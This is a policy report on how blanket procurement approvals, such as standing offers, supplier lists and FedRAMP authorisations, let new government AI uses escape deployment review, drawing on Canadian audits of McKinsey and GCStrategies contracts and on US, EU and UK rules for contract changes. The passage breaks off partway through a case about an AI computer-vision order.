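# How Blanket Approvals Let New AI Uses Skip Review, and Which Review Designs Catch Them

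## What a one-time approval covers and what a deployment review asks

A framework authorisation is an approval that an organisation gives once, to a supplier, contract, cloud service or AI model, and then relies on for many later orders or uses. Governments buy a great deal this way. The UK government's *Guidance on Frameworks* defines a framework as a contract between a public authority and one or more suppliers that provides for later contracts. Canada's equivalent is often a standing offer. Procurement Assistance Canada's *Supplying professional services to the Government of Canada* (2025) describes it as a supplier's offer to provide goods or services at pre-arranged prices and on set terms, if and when a department wants them.

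A single order under such an approval is called a call-up (a call-off in Britain, a task order or delivery order in the United States). Under a standing offer, no contract exists until a department issues a call-up. Each call-up is a separate contract and involves no negotiation, according to the glossary of *Regional Contracting* (2011), a Department of Justice Canada audit report.

Standing offers are attractive mostly because they save time. According to Canada's Office of the Procurement Ombudsman, a department with a standing offer does not have to write a detailed statement of its requirement, set criteria for judging bids or evaluate the bids. Instead, it fills in details such as the quantity, delivery date and address. This also removes the document in which an official would normally have written down what the purchase was for.

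AI purchasing now follows the same pattern on a very large scale. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, negotiates one deal per technology company for the whole government through a programme called OneGov. A 27-month agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026, offers discounted ChatGPT models to federal, state, local and tribal governments with no minimum order. GSA says its OneGov AI deals reach roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, argued for this approach in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, asking whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate separately for similar services.

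Expertise is also scarce. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) spoke with officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that a generalist civil servant with a checklist cannot judge a supplier's claims about training data or bias. The specialist offices they spoke to could help only because governments were buying a few AI systems a year. It therefore makes sense for specialists to examine a product once and share their findings, but problems arise when someone applies those findings to a question the specialists never considered.

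### Four objects of approval

Before people put an AI system to a particular use, a deployment review assesses whether that use is lawful, safe and fit for its purpose. It is one of four different things called approval, and officials who say that a tool "is approved" may mean any of them.

An approval can apply to a supplier. In pre-qualification, a buyer checks firms against set criteria so that they may compete for or receive later orders. The buyer typically learns whether a firm exists, has the experience it advertises and can staff the work, but very little about any one product and nothing about the products the firm will sell next year. Under a Canadian supply arrangement, which fixes only the pool of suppliers, a department still invites bids for a specific requirement, so somebody has to describe the need at the time of the order. Under a standing offer, that description already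 exists, and the department orders by accepting part of the offer.

A one-time approval can instead cover the terms and the price, with negotiators settling what the product costs, who owns the data and who pays when something goes wrong. Lawrence Hale of GSA told FedScoop that data use, integration and deployment stay with each agency. Mike Horton, until recently the acting chief AI officer at the US Department of Transportation, objected that one general statement of work cannot serve the whole government, because agencies do different things with the same product. The European Commission gives a similar warning about frameworks that many authorities share. Neither Hale nor Horton thinks the central deal examines what an agency does with the tool, but Horton also doubts that an agency can hold a supplier to a contract written by someone who didn't know the job.

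A one-time approval can also cover a system's security. The best-known example is FedRAMP, a programme the US government created in 2011 to assess a cloud service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the result. A FedRAMP authorisation establishes that a service's security is "presumptively adequate" for federal use. It is expressly not an endorsement of the product, it does not replace an agency's privacy duties, and each agency must still issue its own authorisation. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* adds that the programme is not an oversight or enforcement body. Assessors examine things like encryption and the provider's security controls. Their task does not include checking whether the output is correct, so a well-secured chatbot can still give a claimant the wrong appeal deadline.

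People most often confuse approval of a product's security with approval of its use, and not only at federal level. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, a 2024 interview study of municipal employees in seven US cities, found that ordinary IT reviews covered security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers did not typically ask whether the software did what the supplier claimed, or whether the data behind it resembled the city's own. In many of those cities, the IT review was the only review that applied to purchased AI.

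Approval of a particular use is the subject of a White House memorandum, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies.) A footnote there keeps the review of an AI use separate from the authorisation of an information system, so an agency cannot offer one in place of the other. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Before deploying such a use an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which records:

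- the intended purpose and the expected benefit, compared with the existing process;
- the quality of the data and the capability of the model, and whether they suit that purpose;
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned remedies;
- the costs, and a schedule and procedure for reassessment;
- the comments of a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development;
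- the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored questionnaire for systems that make or support administrative decisions, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The sections on the impact of the decision and on the data account for 107 of the 169 risk points. A supplier signing a framework contract cannot know most of the answers in those two sections, because they depend on who the claimants are, what they stand to lose and which records the system reads.

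A use review can miss uses too, because it covers only the one described on the form. Both governments also limit the full assessment, one to high-impact uses and the other to uses that involve an administrative decision, so many uses never reach it.

### How an approved system grows

Scope expansion happens when an approved system takes on new uses, data, users, powers or models that reviewers did not consider when they first approved it. Scholars have long called part of this function creep. The AI Now Institute, a research group, gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds and later tracks their attendance. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and that none had properly defined it. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative", and therefore contestable, change in what a data-processing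 system properly does. Each step looks like a continuation of the same activity, but eventually the system is doing something different.

A re-review trigger is a rule that defines which changes require a new review. OMB's trigger is a "significant modification", meaning an update to an AI application, or to the context of its use, that changes the application's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is more concrete. It counts a new population of clients, a different service and an upgrade in analytical capability as modifications that make the rules apply, but not security patches, routine maintenance or minor retraining.

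### One licence and five changes

An invented case shows how the four approvals differ in what they cover. A benefits agency licenses an AI assistant to draft letters to claimants. On the first day, the supplier is on the government's pre-qualified list, a standing offer fixes the price and the data terms, and the agency's security office has authorised the service to handle personal information. A short deployment review has also approved using the assistant to draft letters, with a clerk reading every letter before it goes out. Five things then happen over two years.

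(1) The supplier swaps in a new model. The supplier's status stays the same, and so does the contract if it names the product and allows improvements to it. The security authorisation probably survives too. Rules that FedRAMP (2026) released for public preview require agencies to read providers' reports and consider how changes to a service affect the risk they accepted, so the security office may hear of the swap before the letters unit does. The use approval formally still holds, because the use is still drafting letters. But the agency tested the old model, so nobody knows how often the new one misstates a deadline or invents a ground for refusal. The American and Canadian triggers both depend on whether the change is significant, and finding that out would itself require testing the new model.

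(2) Staff begin to use the assistant to summarise case files. No one places an order, so no one revisits the supplier and price approvals. The security approval holds if the files are no more sensitive than the letters were, which is doubtful for files that contain medical reports. The use approval does not cover summaries, and nobody has examined what they leave out. In Canada, this change would bring the assistant under the directive, because the Government of Canada gives drafting documents as an example of work outside it, while summarising client information for an officer who decides eligibility is inside it. (A letter that sets out the reasons for a refusal already seems close to being covered.) Under OMB's test, coverage would depend on whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision, and so on whether caseworkers still open the file.

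(3) The assistant ranks claims for fraud checks. The supplier, contract and security approvals still hold, and a manager could truthfully say that the agency has an approved tool for this. But the use approval does not cover ranking claims. OMB presumes that detecting fraudulent use of government services is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the agency's action, and having a human make the final decision does not by itself remove that label. Nobody has asked whether the ranking wrongly singles out some groups of claimants, what delay or suspicion a high rank brings, or how a claimant could contest it.

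(4) A second department, which handles housing support, joins the contract. The supplier is the same, and the terms cover the new department if they were written like OneGov's. The housing department can reuse the security assessment but must make its own decision to authorise the service. The benefits agency's use approval stays valid for the benefits agency. The danger is that the housing department will treat that approval as its own, even though its claimants, legislation and letters are all different and the tests used none of them.

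(5) The assistant gains the power to change records. If the supplier ships this as a feature of the same product, the supplier and price approvals still hold. The authorisation of the cloud service may hold too, since the new risk is largely on the agency's side, in the connection that lets the assistant write to the claims database. The use approval relied on a clerk reading each letter, but that safeguard no longer works because an altered bank detail or closed claim may never appear in a letter. Nobody has checked who can reverse a wrong entry, whether the log separates the assistant's changes from a clerk's, or whether text in a claimant's uploaded document could steer the assistant.

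The supplier and price approvals can remain valid after all five changes. They are also the easiest to look up, which may be why "we already have a contract for that" is so often accepted as an answer.

### Avoidance and drift

Part of such a history could be deliberate avoidance, where somebody knows a review is due and arranges things so that it does not happen. For example, an official might describe the fraud ranking as "workflow support", or a supplier might release a major new capability as a minor update. Zick and colleagues had a Harvard laboratory look for ways to defeat the purpose of one procurement checklist while complying with its text. Most of the tricks the laboratory found involved a supplier or developer reading a requirement narrowly, for instance by declaring an algorithm too complex to explain. This was a brainstorming exercise, so it shows that avoidance is possible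 but not how many suppliers practise it.

In ordinary drift, people follow the rules, but none of the rules applies to the new use. The same paper describes a real case much like the invented one. A government bought a case management system to help welfare caseworkers evaluate claims, and the component that ordered the cases turned out to use AI. Nobody had planned for AI when the purchase began, so the AI-specific checks never started, and the process had no later point at which to start them. Officials also told Zick and colleagues that some agencies did not know the checklists existed. One said their office was most often asked whether a system was risky enough to need review, which is not a question people would ask if they were trying to avoid review.

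Official exemptions make it easier for AI tools to drift into uses that nobody has reviewed. OMB's companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), likely exempts AI that suggests text inside a common word processor. If the letter-drafting assistant had been added to software the agency already owned, the AI purchasing rules might never have applied to it. In Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026), GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described OneGov as a route for agencies that want to experiment with low-risk uses. Yet the discount in the later OpenAI agreement applies to tokens, the units of text suppliers use to measure usage, and the price per token is the same whether the model is writing a thank-you letter or producing a fraud score.

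The same gap allows both deliberate avoidance and unintended drift. Either way, the file contains a valid contract, a valid order and no review, and it seldom records a motive. Some agencies report the risk level of their own systems, and an official who enters "low" may be evasive, mistaken or just busy. City employees in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* described suppliers who brought AI in under existing contracts, and two of them said that suppliers would not let their cities opt out of new features. These accounts are good evidence that unreviewed AI arrives under old agreements, but they do not establish whether the suppliers meant to get around a review or were shipping the same update to every customer. Most of the available evidence has this limit, which matters for the choice of remedy. Penalties for evasion do nothing about drift, while a review that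 starts only when staff report their own changes will catch those who report honestly but miss anyone who wants to avoid it.

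## Standing offers and supplier lists: how orders are placed and what auditors found

Drift is hard to study directly because it seldom leaves a record. Call-ups are easier to study because each one is a contract with its own file, and auditors in Canada have examined dozens of these files in recent years. They checked competition, value for money and security clearance but not AI risk, so their figures do not show how often an AI use escapes review. The figures do show which checks officials carry out and which they skip once a supplier is approved, and there is no obvious reason why officials would be more careful when an order involves AI.

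### One order from start to finish

The most detailed example is a standing offer for benchmarking, a service that compares an organisation's performance with that of similar organisations. Canada's central purchasing department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, set it up with the consulting firm McKinsey & Company in February 2021. Over the next two years, three departments and agencies and two Crown corporations (state-owned companies) placed 19 call-ups under it, worth up to C$42.4 million before tax. The department's internal auditors later reviewed the files, and its *Assurance report* lets readers follow an order step by step.

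The central purchaser qualifies a supplier before anyone knows exactly what they will buy, preferably through competition. Canadian rules allow a contract without bids only if there is an emergency, the value is small (up to $40,000 for services), bidding would be against the public interest, or only one firm can do the work. Officials relied on the last exception for McKinsey, arguing that nobody else could use its survey data. But they acknowledged in their own file that other firms could do benchmarking, and the internal auditors found no sign that anyone had researched the alternatives. Cost analysts judged the prices fair. Staff also ran an integrity check, which looks for grounds to bar a supplier from government business. They do this when they set up the standing offer and do not repeat it for each call-up.

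All 19 call-ups were above the $200,000 ceiling, so each needed the central purchaser's approval. Larger orders needed a more senior signature, up to the minister's. The software that worked out who had to sign had a fault, and for one call-up it required a manager's approval instead of the minister's.

The client department then makes its request and is supposed to write its own statement of work, but only one of the 19 call-ups had one. Another 17 referred to the standing offer's general text, which was written before the need arose, or to McKinsey's own proposal. The Comptroller General's office, which oversees internal audit across the government, confirmed that reusing the standing offer's text was not enough. That is stricter than the Procurement Ombudsman's general description of standing offers, and some officials may have been following the looser interpretation.

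The department must also record which of the four exceptions allows it to skip competition. The central purchaser already did this for the standing offer as a whole, but every call-up is a separate contract and needs its own justification. A contracting officer at the central purchaser should then check that the standing offer covers the order. After that, finance staff confirm that the money is available, and the officer signs the order.

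Officials made four amendments to these call-ups and explained all of them, but two call-ups and two amendments had end dates later than the standing offer's.

| Check on a call-up | Who is responsible | McKinsey call-ups with evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Price matches the standing offer | Contracting officer | 19 of 19 |
| Money is available | Finance staff | 19 of 19 |
| Someone decided whether the work needs security clearance | Client department, with the contracting officer | 19 of 19 |
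| Signatory has the right rank | Central purchaser | 14 of 19 |
| Order fits the standing offer | Contracting officer | 5 of 19 |
| Department wrote its own statement of work | Client department | 1 of 19 |
| Department justified skipping competition | Client department, with the contracting officer | 1 of 19 |

Officials nearly always completed the checks that produced a number or a standard form. They mostly skipped those that required a written explanation of what the order was for and why this was the right way to buy it. A missing document does not prove that nobody considered the question, and the department said that staff absences and off-site paper storage had kept some records from the auditors. But the officer approving the next order would also have had no written explanation to consult.

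### The AI Source List

For AI, Canada uses a pool of pre-qualified suppliers called the AI Source List. The suppliers compete for each piece of work, so the list resembles a supply arrangement more than a standing offer. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*, 87 suppliers responded to the first invitation in 2018, and in January 2019 the department published a list of the 74 that qualified. Departments had to send their AI requirements to a central AI procurement team, which told them how to proceed. The first contract followed in July 2019. A later version of the same document reports 145 suppliers and names Health Canada, the immigration department and the department that runs employment benefits among the users. The Government of Canada's *List of interested Artificial Intelligence (AI) suppliers* now has more than 240 entries, including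 McKinsey.

To get on the list, a supplier has to show that it has delivered AI work before. The questions and answers in CanadaBuys' *AI-IA Artificial Intelligence Source List*, a notice on the government's tender site, give the rules as they stood in 2020:

- The supplier must have delivered AI products or services, as prime contractor or subcontractor, in at least one of three areas: insights and predictive modelling, machine interactions, or cognitive automation.
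- The projects must be complete and must fall within the previous three years.
- Each project needs a description of its scope, complexity and results, and at least one reference.
- The supplier must declare any foreign criminal charges or convictions similar to those that can bar a firm from government work.

Three bands limit the value of the contracts a supplier can win. Band 1 allows contracts up to $1 million (an amendment raised the limit from $500,000), Band 2 up to $4 million and Band 3 up to $37.5 million. Band 3 required a supplier to have delivered at least five projects. One firm asked how the rule would treat a company with five one-month projects and another with a single year-long project in four stages. Officials replied that stages do not count as separate projects, and did not object to the one-month projects.

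The bands therefore track a supplier's experience and the size of a contract, neither of which is a good guide to how the AI might affect people. For example, a $30 million system for sorting satellite images needs a Band 3 supplier, while a Band 1 supplier can provide a $300,000 model that picks out benefit claims for investigation.

CanadaBuys' *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List*, the 2026 notice, keeps the original arrangement, in which suppliers who meet the mandatory criteria join the list and departments then run competitions among them for particular needs. Nobody approves a use, or even a product, at the qualification stage. As under a supply arrangement, the department must describe what it wants before anyone can bid, but that description covers the use as the department imagined it when it asked for bids. The evaluators then decide which supplier best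 meets the requirement. The department's algorithmic impact assessment, a separate exercise, addresses whether it should use AI for that purpose.

The government has tried to link the list to the impact assessment, but only loosely. Suppliers may pledge to ask their government clients for the assessment results so that they can build in suitable safeguards. The pledge is not legally binding, and officials ignore it when they evaluate bids. Just over a quarter of the suppliers on the list have made it. The qualification criteria do not reveal whether a client has done an assessment, but a supplier who keeps the pledge could at least notice when one is missing.

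### Ninety-seven contracts with one firm

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Professional Services Contracts* (2024) covers all 97 contracts that 20 federal organisations awarded to McKinsey between January 2011 and February 2023, not just those under the benchmarking standing offer. The contracts were worth about $209 million, of which the organisations had spent about $200 million. Organisations awarded 69 of the 97 without competition. Auditors checked 92 for compliance with purchasing rules, since the documents for the other five no longer existed, and judged value for money on a representative sample of 33.

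In 15 of the 33 sampled contracts, the file did not explain what need the contract was supposed to meet. In 30, nobody had made a sufficiently detailed cost estimate before the proposal arrived. Of the 26 that lasted a month or more, 15 lacked evidence that anyone had monitored the work.

The national auditors, like the internal auditors, found that 18 of the 19 call-ups on the benchmarking standing offer lacked the required justification for skipping competition. The two counts are not independent, because the national auditors relied on internal audits wherever they judged them sound. The national auditors also found that the central purchaser had not asked for justifications before issuing the contracts. They thought its case for giving McKinsey a standing offer without competition had been weak, so each later order depended on a doubtful approval that nobody had reconsidered.

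Some orders also went beyond benchmarking. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that two National Defence call-ups from November 2021 included services outside the standing offer's scope, and said that the central purchaser should have challenged them. The purchasing department's list shows only two National Defence call-ups that month, one to identify gaps in the capabilities needed for the Navy's digital programme and the other to assess a system for managing complaints. Briefing material in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2025) lists other call-ups with titles such as "Leadership Counseling" and "Agile Pilot". The standing offer's description made this easier because it allowed benchmarking to support "digital modernization and other large transformation initiatives", which could describe many kinds of consulting.

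One call-up did involve AI. In March 2021 the Navy used a standing offer for performance comparisons to order about $1 million of help with an AI-driven fleet management tool, including an assessment of its own readiness to use the tool. Neither audit reviewed the tool itself, but the Navy may have done so elsewhere.

These rates may be better or worse for other suppliers, and other countries' frameworks run under different rules. Parliament asked for an audit of this one firm, which received 0.27% of what departments and agencies spent on similar categories of service. But nine of the ten departments and agencies and eight of the ten Crown corporations broke their own purchasing rules or guidance at least once, so it is hard to blame a single careless office.

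### How $22,000 became $5.0 million

The auditors also found eight chains of contracts, in which an organisation awarded McKinsey a first contract and then further ones, without competition, for continuing or related work. The eight original contracts and the 22 that followed were worth about $58 million in total. In four of the chains, the organisation had put the first contract out to competition. Canada Post, for example, held a competition for a $3.7 million contract and then awarded seven more without one, for a total of $16.5 million.

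National Defence's chain grew from a $22,000 contract in August 2019 to a total of about $5.0 million. The chain at Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs employment benefits and pensions, grew from $35,000 in August 2020 to about $5.8 million. The auditors published only the first contract and the total for each chain, but the purchasing department's list of call-ups can be used to reconstruct the steps in between. Once 14.975% sales tax is removed, three Navy call-ups and three from the employment department give sums that match the auditors' totals.

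| | National Defence: order | Running total | Employment department: order | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contract | $22,000 (August 2019) | $0.02m | $35,000 (August 2020) | $0.03m |
| First call-up | $1.74m (22 March 2021) | $1.76m | $0.30m (24 March 2021) | $0.33m |
| Second call-up | $0.94m (25 March 2021) | $2.70m | $0.45m (25 October 2021) | $0.78m |
| Third call-up | $2.30m (3 November 2021) | $5.00m | $4.99m (16 August 2022) | $5.78m |

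National Defence committed about 227 times the value of its first contract, and the employment department about 165 times. The largest of the four orders in the National Defence chain was $2.30 million, less than half the total, so an official told to scrutinize any order above $2.5 million would have let all four through.

A size limit might well have caught the last order in the employment department's chain, which made up 86% of the total. But the reviewer would have seen one large order, with nothing to show that it continued a relationship that began with a $35,000 contract awarded without competition.

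The legal reason for skipping competition also changed. Both first contracts were small enough to qualify for the exception for low-value work. The call-ups were far too large for that exception and relied instead on the claim used to justify the standing offer, that only McKinsey could do the job. No one ever had to explain why $5.0 million of related work should go to one firm without a competition.

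All six call-ups were above $200,000, so the central purchaser had to approve every one, and the figures do not suggest that officials kept them small to stay below a threshold. The central purchaser did receive two Navy orders dated three days apart. Federal policy forbids splitting a contract to avoid the proper approval, but the internal auditors could not tell whether anyone had done so, because the files held too little information about what the departments intended at the time. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada noted that both departments had waited more than a year for the McKinsey standing offer to exist, although other standing offers might have provided the benchmarking they wanted. It could not establish why they had waited. The delay looks a little like a preference for one supplier, but it could also be ordinary inertia.

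A common reason for continuing with McKinsey was that it already knew the buyer's business. The Business Development Bank of Canada and Export Development Canada both argued that a new competition would therefore cost more. They made this argument for two contracts in the auditors' sample, but the saving had been calculated for only one. AI suppliers could make a similar argument once their system is connected to a department's records, and they may often be right. But the argument gets stronger with each order, even if no one has reviewed the orders as a whole.

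Changes to an AI system can add up in the same way, but they are harder to total than dollars. In the benefits agency example, a reviewer who compared each change only with the one before it might never compare the ranking tool with the letter-writer that the agency originally approved. An official can total four invoices in a minute, but judging how far a system has moved from its first purpose requires a written description of that purpose. In 18 of the 19 McKinsey call-ups, the department had not written such a description.

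### Why repeat requests went through

The central purchaser had a duty to steer departments towards appropriate contracts. Andrew Hayes, the deputy auditor general, told a parliamentary committee that the purchaser had not questioned departments that sought several McKinsey contracts for a similar purpose within a short time (Hayes (2025), in *Professional Services Contracts*). The internal audit suggests several reasons for this.

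Managers assigned files to contracting officers as they came in. Nobody reviewed the files together to see whether one department kept returning to one supplier, so two officers could each approve a Navy order without knowing about the other's. An officer who did notice repeat orders might not have found them odd, since standing offers exist so that departments can order again. The internal auditors wrote that standing offers carry a minimal inherent risk of contract splitting.

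It was also unclear whether officers were supposed to challenge the client, because the government's purchasing manual described the central purchaser's role in defining requirements only as "contributing". Public Services and Procurement Canada recommended clarifying this, and asked for a proper challenge when one department might award several contracts to the same supplier in a short period. Without a statement of work or a justification, an officer who wanted to object would have had little specific to dispute.

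The risk ratings did not help. Staff rate each purchase for complexity and risk, and send the riskier ones to more senior people. They rated the McKinsey contracts at the lower end for complexity and between low and medium-high for risk. The department also reviewed a random sample of files after awarding the contracts, but the sample included only one of its 24 McKinsey contracts. The reviewers correctly found that this file lacked documentation.

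All of this can happen without bad faith. The internal auditors found no conflicts of interest and no sign that the minister's office had influenced the awards. An AI review that relies on a central office to spot a pattern would face the same obstacles.

### What pre-qualification left unchecked

A second audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Professional Services Contracts with GCStrategies Inc* (2025), covers supplier lists rather than standing offers. GCStrategies was an Ottawa staffing company that found IT contractors for the government and did none of the IT work itself. Auditors counted 106 contracts between the company and 31 federal organisations from April 2015 to March 2024, worth up to $92.7 million, of which the government paid about $64.5 million. They set aside four contracts they had examined before and drew 35 at random from the other 102. They designed the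 sample to support conclusions about those 35 contracts only, so the percentages do not describe all government purchasing.

Organisations had awarded 83% of the sampled contracts under supply arrangements. The central purchaser had pre-qualified GCStrategies under five of these, starting in January 2017, but each organisation was still responsible for evaluating the company and the people it proposed. In a third of the contracts, the organisation could not show that the contractors had the experience and qualifications for the work, usually because it had never specified the requirements or had never checked whether the contractors met them. In 21% of the contracts that required security clearance, people worked throughout the contract without a clearance on file. In 46% of the sampled contracts, there was little or no evidence that the organisation had received everything it paid for.

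Buyers may have been less careful because the company was on a list, but the auditors did not test this, and buyers might have been equally careless with a firm they found themselves. However, in all 35 contracts, the organisation had explained why it needed the contract, while almost half of the sampled McKinsey files had no such explanation. Perhaps having to run a competition makes departments write down what they want. The two audits cover different firms and kinds of work, so this is only weak evidence for preferring arrangements like the AI Source List to standing offers.

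A department can also choose a list because it includes a particular supplier. The border agency and the industry department each planned to use one supply arrangement, learned that McKinsey was not on it, and then changed their requirements so they could use another. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found no other documents supporting the switch. A department that wanted a particular AI supplier could presumably do the same.

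### Existing rules and new limits

Karen Hogan, the auditor general, made no recommendations in the GCStrategies report. "I don't believe the government needs more procurement rules," she said in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Federal organizations frequently failed to follow procurement rules* (2025). She wanted officials to understand and follow the existing rules. Hayes repeated the point to the committee that October.

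Her view fits the 18 missing justifications well. Officials ignored a clear rule that applied to every call-up, and they would have ignored a second one too. Her view fits the chains less well, because National Defence could have written a flawless justification for each order without anyone having to defend the total. The central purchaser was supposed to challenge such totals, but its duty was so loosely defined that it is hard to say which existing rule an officer broke by not adding up the four orders.

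The purchasing department has since tightened enforcement of an existing rule and announced new limits. Arianne Reza, its deputy minister, told the same committee that client departments must now give a clear justification when they use a national standing offer that had no competition. This was mostly required before, but now someone checks it. She also announced new limits on value, duration and amendments, without giving figures. These limits work even when nobody notices a pattern. McKinsey's benchmarking standing offer expired in February 2023, and the department let the similar ones with other firms end in 2024.

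Other changes concern task authorisations, which are orders for specific work under an existing contract. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada, each one must now set out clear tasks and name its project, and staff must complete a checklist. The department also suspended other departments' power to issue these orders under its contracts until they adopted the new measures. Lightbound (2025), in *Statement from Minister Lightbound in response to the Auditor General's report*, listed clearer work requirements and better documentation among the steps already taken. The suspension looks the most likely of these measures to change behaviour, because departments cannot place orders under these contracts until they comply. Requiring orders to name the project could also help with AI, since an order for "fraud ranking" gives a reviewer more reason to ask questions than one for "AI services".

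It is too early to say how well the changes work, and the 2024 auditors did not examine them. The department reports that a new compliance office has reviewed more than 1,200 files and trained more than 600 officers, but those figures measure activity, and a bad purchase can still have a complete file. The new limits are on money and time, so they would not stop a change of use that costs nothing extra, such as using a licensed letter-writing assistant to rank claims.

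Departments also know little about how a supplier has performed elsewhere. The GCStrategies auditors found that no federal organisation collected government-wide information on suppliers' rates or performance. In September 2025, the purchasing department began scoring suppliers on its own contracts above $100,000. It plans to use the scores in future selections, but the programme currently excludes contracts under standing offers and supply arrangements.

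## When an order falls outside its contract, and who can object

In 2024, more than two years after officials placed two National Defence orders under the McKinsey standing offer, Canadian auditors concluded that the orders had gone beyond it. In the United States and Europe, a rival company can raise the same objection almost at once. Rivals often do, so judges and lawmakers have had to decide how far an order or amendment can depart from the contract that suppliers originally competed for. Their tests are a little like re-review triggers, but they cover only whether a change departs from what bidders expected, not how it affects the public.

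### The American scope test

The leading American case is *AT&T Communications, Inc. v. Wiltel, Inc.* (1993). In 1986, GSA invited bids for FTS2000, a telecommunications system for the whole federal government, and AT&T won the larger share. In March 1992, AT&T proposed adding a circuit called T3, which was 28 times as fast as the fastest comparable circuit in the contract, and GSA agreed within four weeks. The addition was worth about $100 million, and two competitors, WilTel and MCI, argued that GSA should have opened it to competition. A contract appeals board sided with them, but the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for federal contract disputes, reversed the board.

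US law requires agencies to buy through full and open competition, but it does not say when amending a contract requires a new competition. Judges started from an older rule on "cardinal change", under which a government breaches its contract if it alters the work so drastically that the supplier must do a materially different job. They adapted the rule to compare the amended contract with the one that bidders originally competed for. If the two are materially different, the agency must hold a new competition. Much depends on whether the original bidders would reasonably have expected that kind of change.

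The judges applied the test in a way that favours broad contracts. They compared the contracts as a whole, and so found that the board had been wrong to compare a T3 line with the older T1 line. AT&T provided comprehensive telecommunications services both before and after the amendment. The judges also inferred bidders' expectations from the breadth of the original text, which included a clause inviting suppliers to propose improvements. They acknowledged that a broad competition "may validate a broader range of later modifications without further bid procedures".

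The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress and rules on objections to federal purchases, applies essentially the same test to orders. It looks for changes in the type of work, the duration and the cost, and considers whether the original invitation warned bidders that such orders might follow. According to GAO's *C3.ai, Inc* (2020), a "logical connection" between a broadly worded contract and a later order is enough to count as that warning.

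### Which orders a company can protest

A formal objection to a federal purchase is called a protest, and Congress has made orders much harder to protest than contracts. Defence agencies can issue an order without a new public notice or a new competition, as PolicyRisk's *Task and Delivery Order Contracts* summarises the law, although firms that share a contract must normally each get a fair chance at the order. A 1994 statute then rules out most protests about issuing an order. It leaves two main openings:

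- A company may argue that the order increases the scope, period or maximum value of the underlying contract, whatever the order is worth.
- A company may protest on other grounds if the order is large enough. For defence agencies the order must exceed $35 million, according to GAO's *JDSAT, Inc* (2026). The figure was $25 million as recently as 2024. For civilian agencies the threshold is $10 million, as GAO's *Tribal Health, LLC* (2025) confirms. Only GAO can hear these protests.

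Below those values, a competitor may have no way to complain if an agency breaks other purchasing rules. In *Anduril Industries, Inc*, a defence technology company protested to GAO against an Air Force order. GAO considered and rejected the argument that the order exceeded its contract, but refused to consider whether the terms unfairly restricted competition, because the order was worth less than $25 million.

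Companies must also protest to GAO within ten days of when they knew, or should have known, their grounds. Protests don't help if a competitor never hears about a change, or if there is no order to protest, as when the benefits agency's staff began using their letter-writing assistant to summarise case files.

### Percentage limits in the EU and UK

Article 72 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the EU's main law on public purchasing, sets numerical limits on amendments to both contracts and frameworks. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 has similar rules in section 74 and Schedule 8.

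| Change to a services contract | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase in value | Up to 10% of the original value in total, and below the value at which the directive applies | Up to 10% for each change, with all such changes together below the Act's threshold |
| Necessary extra services, or events nobody could foresee | Up to 50% of the original value for each change | Up to 50% of the contract's estimated value |
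| Longer duration | No fixed percentage | Substantial if it changes the maximum term by more than 10% |
| Wider scope | Substantial if it extends the scope considerably | Substantial if it materially changes the scope by adding a kind of service the contract did not already provide for |

For building works, the 10% value limits rise to 15%. The 50% allowances come with conditions. For example, buyers can use the EU allowance for extra services only if switching suppliers would be impractical for economic or technical reasons and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicate costs. Because the EU's 50% limit applies to each change separately, two extensions of €500,000 could double a €1 million contract, although the directive forbids buyers from using successive changes to avoid the rules.

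Outside these allowances, an EU buyer needs a new competition if a change is "substantial", meaning it makes the contract materially different in character. A change always counts as substantial if it would have attracted other bidders or produced a different winner, or if it shifts the economic balance in the supplier's favour. A buyer can avoid a new competition by describing the change in advance in a clear and precise review clause. It can allow changes of any value, as long as they do not alter the overall nature of the contract.

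Like the new Canadian limits, these percentages would not catch the benefits agency if it started ranking claims at no extra cost. Whether it needs a new competition then depends on how the contract describes the services. (An AI product can also undergo a "substantial modification" under product safety law, but that is a different test.)

### Percipient.ai and the geospatial agency

The most prominent American lawsuit over an AI order was about who may sue. In 2020, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the federal government, invited bids for SAFFIRE, a programme to build a repository for visual intelligence and a computer-vision system, which uses AI to extract information from images. In January 2021, NGA awarded the whole contract to CACI, a government contractor, and at the same time issued Task Order 1, which directed CACI to develop and deliver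 the computer-vision system.

Percipient.ai sold a computer-vision platform called Mirage but could not build the repository, so it did not bid. It was relying on a law that requires defence agencies to use commercial products as far as practicable and to make sure their contractors research the market for such products.

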